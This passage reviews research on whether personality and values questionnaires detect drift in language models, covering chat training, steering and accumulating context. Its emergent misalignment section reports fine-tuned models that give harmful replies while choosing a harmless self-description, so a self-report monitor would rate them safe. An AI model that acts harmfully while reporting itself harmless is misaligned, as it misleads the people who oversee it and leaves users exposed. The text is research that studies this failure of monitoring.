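Chat training also changed the questionnaire scores and the replies in different ways. In the four models the study compared before and after this training, much the same values rose and fell in the replies (average cosine of 0.78 between models). But within each model, the changes in the replies were unrelated to the changes in PVQ-40 scores (−0.10). Anyone who checked only whether the scores and the replies had both changed would have counted this as agreement.

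### Harmful models that describe themselves as harmless

The most worrying outcome for a drift study is a change in conduct that the questionnaire does not detect. Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) found clear examples in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*. They trained Qwen 2.5 32B on six kinds of bad material, such as insecure code and risky financial advice. Each kind made the model harmful on unrelated subjects too. They counted how many of 350 questions drew at least one harmful reply in ten attempts. They also showed the models descriptions of a well-behaved AI and a harmful one, and asked which they resembled more.

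| Training material | Questions with a harmful reply | Chose the harmful AI |
|---|---|---|
| Bad financial, medical or sports advice | 87–93% | 96–100% |
| Insecure code | 65% | 0% |
| Bad legal advice | 92% | 0% |
| Bad security advice | 97% | 0% |

The last three models never chose the harmful AI, although two of them were as harmful as the models that nearly always chose it. A monitoring system based on this question would have classified all three as safe.

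Other question formats detected part of the change. On the mixed-format self-assessment that Vaugrante and colleagues had used, the same three models scored between 0.28 and 0.41, up from 0.04 before the training. These scores are still closer to harmless than to harmful, so a model that must choose between the two extremes may reasonably choose the harmless one. Such a forced choice is unsuitable for detecting gradual drift because the answer does not change until the self-description passes the midpoint between them.

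The models weren't much better at recognising their own replies. When the model trained on insecure code had to pick its own reply out of two, it was right 97% of the time when its own reply was harmless, but only 14% when it was harmful. It seems to have chosen the reply that fitted its self-assessment. In a preliminary analysis, Weckauff and colleagues also found that harmful behaviour and self-assessment corresponded to nearly independent directions in each model's activations, so one could change without the other.

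In GPT-4.1, by contrast, self-ratings largely followed harmful behaviour, even after training on insecure code. Whether they do so therefore depends on the model, the question or both. But even GPT-4.1's answers recovered faster than its conduct. Vaugrante and colleagues also asked what the models would prefer to do in hypothetical situations. After training on wrong trivia answers, the models chose the harmful option 92% of the time, and after corrective training only 9% of the time, but many of their actual replies were still harmful. If a score rises during a conversation and later returns to its starting point, the behaviour may not have.

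### Changing a trait from inside the model

Researchers can also change a trait through activation steering, in which they add a fixed pattern of numbers to the model's activations while it processes text. They don't need to describe the trait in the prompt or retrain the model. Frising and Balcells (2025), in *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs*, derived such patterns for the Big Five from Llama 3.3 70B's portrayals of 406 fictional characters.

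To test the pattern for extraversion, they gave the model five extraverted and five introverted statements and had it choose the five that suited it best. With the best version of the pattern, the model went from choosing introverted statements to choosing extraverted ones as they increased the steering. But when it answered open questions, for example about a difficult decision, they saw little change in its answers. They had no numerical measure for these answers, and they warn that the effect may have been too subtle to see or that the topics may have left little room for personality. So it isn't certain that only the questionnaire answers changed.

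Steering changed the choices in steps and had no effect below a certain strength. Drift inside the model could likewise build up over many messages before it affected a single choice. Steering also had no effect on the choices when the prompt described an extraverted character. Questionnaire answers, like free self-descriptions, may therefore keep following a system prompt even when something else in the model has changed.

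In *FATE-5*, Cho, Kim and Cheong (2026) compared five ways of giving a model chosen levels of the Big Five traits and measured the results in both dialogue and questionnaires. In the dialogue test, two copies of a model with different target profiles talked for ten turns, and judge models chose which copy had more of a given trait. In the questionnaire test, the researchers raised the target for one trait from 0 to 100 and correlated it with the model's score. They asked for the rating either as a single digit or conversationally. The table shows some of the most informative results.

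| Method and model | Correct judgements of the dialogue (chance is 50%) | Correlation, single digit | Correlation, conversational |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering, Llama-3-8B | 77% | 0.15 | 0.45 |
| PsychAdapter, Llama-3-8B | 77% | −0.10 | 0.67 |
| Target scores in the prompt, OLMo-2-13B | 51% | 0.94 | 0.65 |
| FATE-5, Llama-3-8B | 75% | 0.99 | 0.99 |

PsychAdapter is a small trained module that adjusts the activations to fit a target profile. It changed Llama-3-8B's dialogue recognisably, but the change did not show up at all in the single-digit ratings and showed up fairly well in the conversational ones. Writing the target scores into OLMo-2-13B's prompt had the opposite result. The ratings followed the target closely, but the judges could do no better than guess from the dialogue.

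The dialogue figures are rough because each is based on 100 conversations. The judge models gave the steered Llama dialogues only 2.6 out of 100 for naturalness, so that result is weak evidence about ordinary conduct. They gave the PsychAdapter dialogues 14.7, but human raters gave them 53.6 and identified the trait correctly 71% of the time.

The researchers' own method, FATE-5, changed both measures, but they had trained it to give the right questionnaire answers as well as suitable dialogue. They tested it on different questionnaires, so it hadn't just memorised the items. Without the questionnaire training, the score from judgements of its dialogue fell to 51%. This suggests that learning to report a trait can help a model express it, at least with this method. It doesn't show that questionnaire scores and dialogue would change together in a model that wasn't trained to match them.

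### Changes that build up during a conversation

A deliberate persona change may differ from drift in ways that affect whether scores and conduct change together. A persona prompt often names the trait, and training changes the model's weights. Both kinds of change are usually larger and more sudden than drift.

A questionnaire that passes a steering test may still fail to track drift in the same models, as an experiment by Martorell and Bianchi shows. When they steered the models towards a state such as happiness or interest, ratings of that state moved in the expected direction in 25 of 32 combinations of model and state. A judge model could usually detect the change in ordinary replies as well. Yet in normal conversation, three of the four ratings drifted in the opposite direction to the internal measures. One possible reason is that the researchers steered the models while they answered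 the rating question, whereas the conversation had affected them earlier, and the question itself could disturb that effect.

In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) measured how models' stated positions and actions changed as context built up. The models debated moral and safety questions, faced another model trying to persuade them, or read and researched political topics. Before and after, each model chose between two opposing statements and did a task in which its actions implied a position. For example, a supporter of veganism might be expected to pick a vegan restaurant. The table shows how often the stated position and the action changed.

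| Model and activity | Stated position changed | Action changed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, persuasion | 72.7% | 43.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 24.9% | 40.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, reading | 13.0% | 25.6% |
| GPT-5, research | 1.7% | 9.9% |

Statements and actions both changed in every case, but neither was consistently more sensitive. After GPT-5 had done its research, a questionnaire would have shown almost no drift, although about one in ten of its actions had changed. The percentages don't show whether a model's statements and actions changed on the same topics, and some answers might have changed if the questions had only been repeated. The study also concerns opinions, which may shift more easily than traits or basic values.

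Geng and colleagues also found a difference in timing when they varied the length of the persuasion from two to ten rounds. Most of the change in GPT-5's and Claude Sonnet 4's stated positions appeared early, while their actions kept changing as the conversation grew longer. If personality ratings follow the same course as stated positions, they could be nearly identical at messages 10 and 200 even though the model's conduct had changed considerably. A probe before the first message would reveal the early shift in ratings, but detecting the later change in conduct would require repeated tests of conduct.
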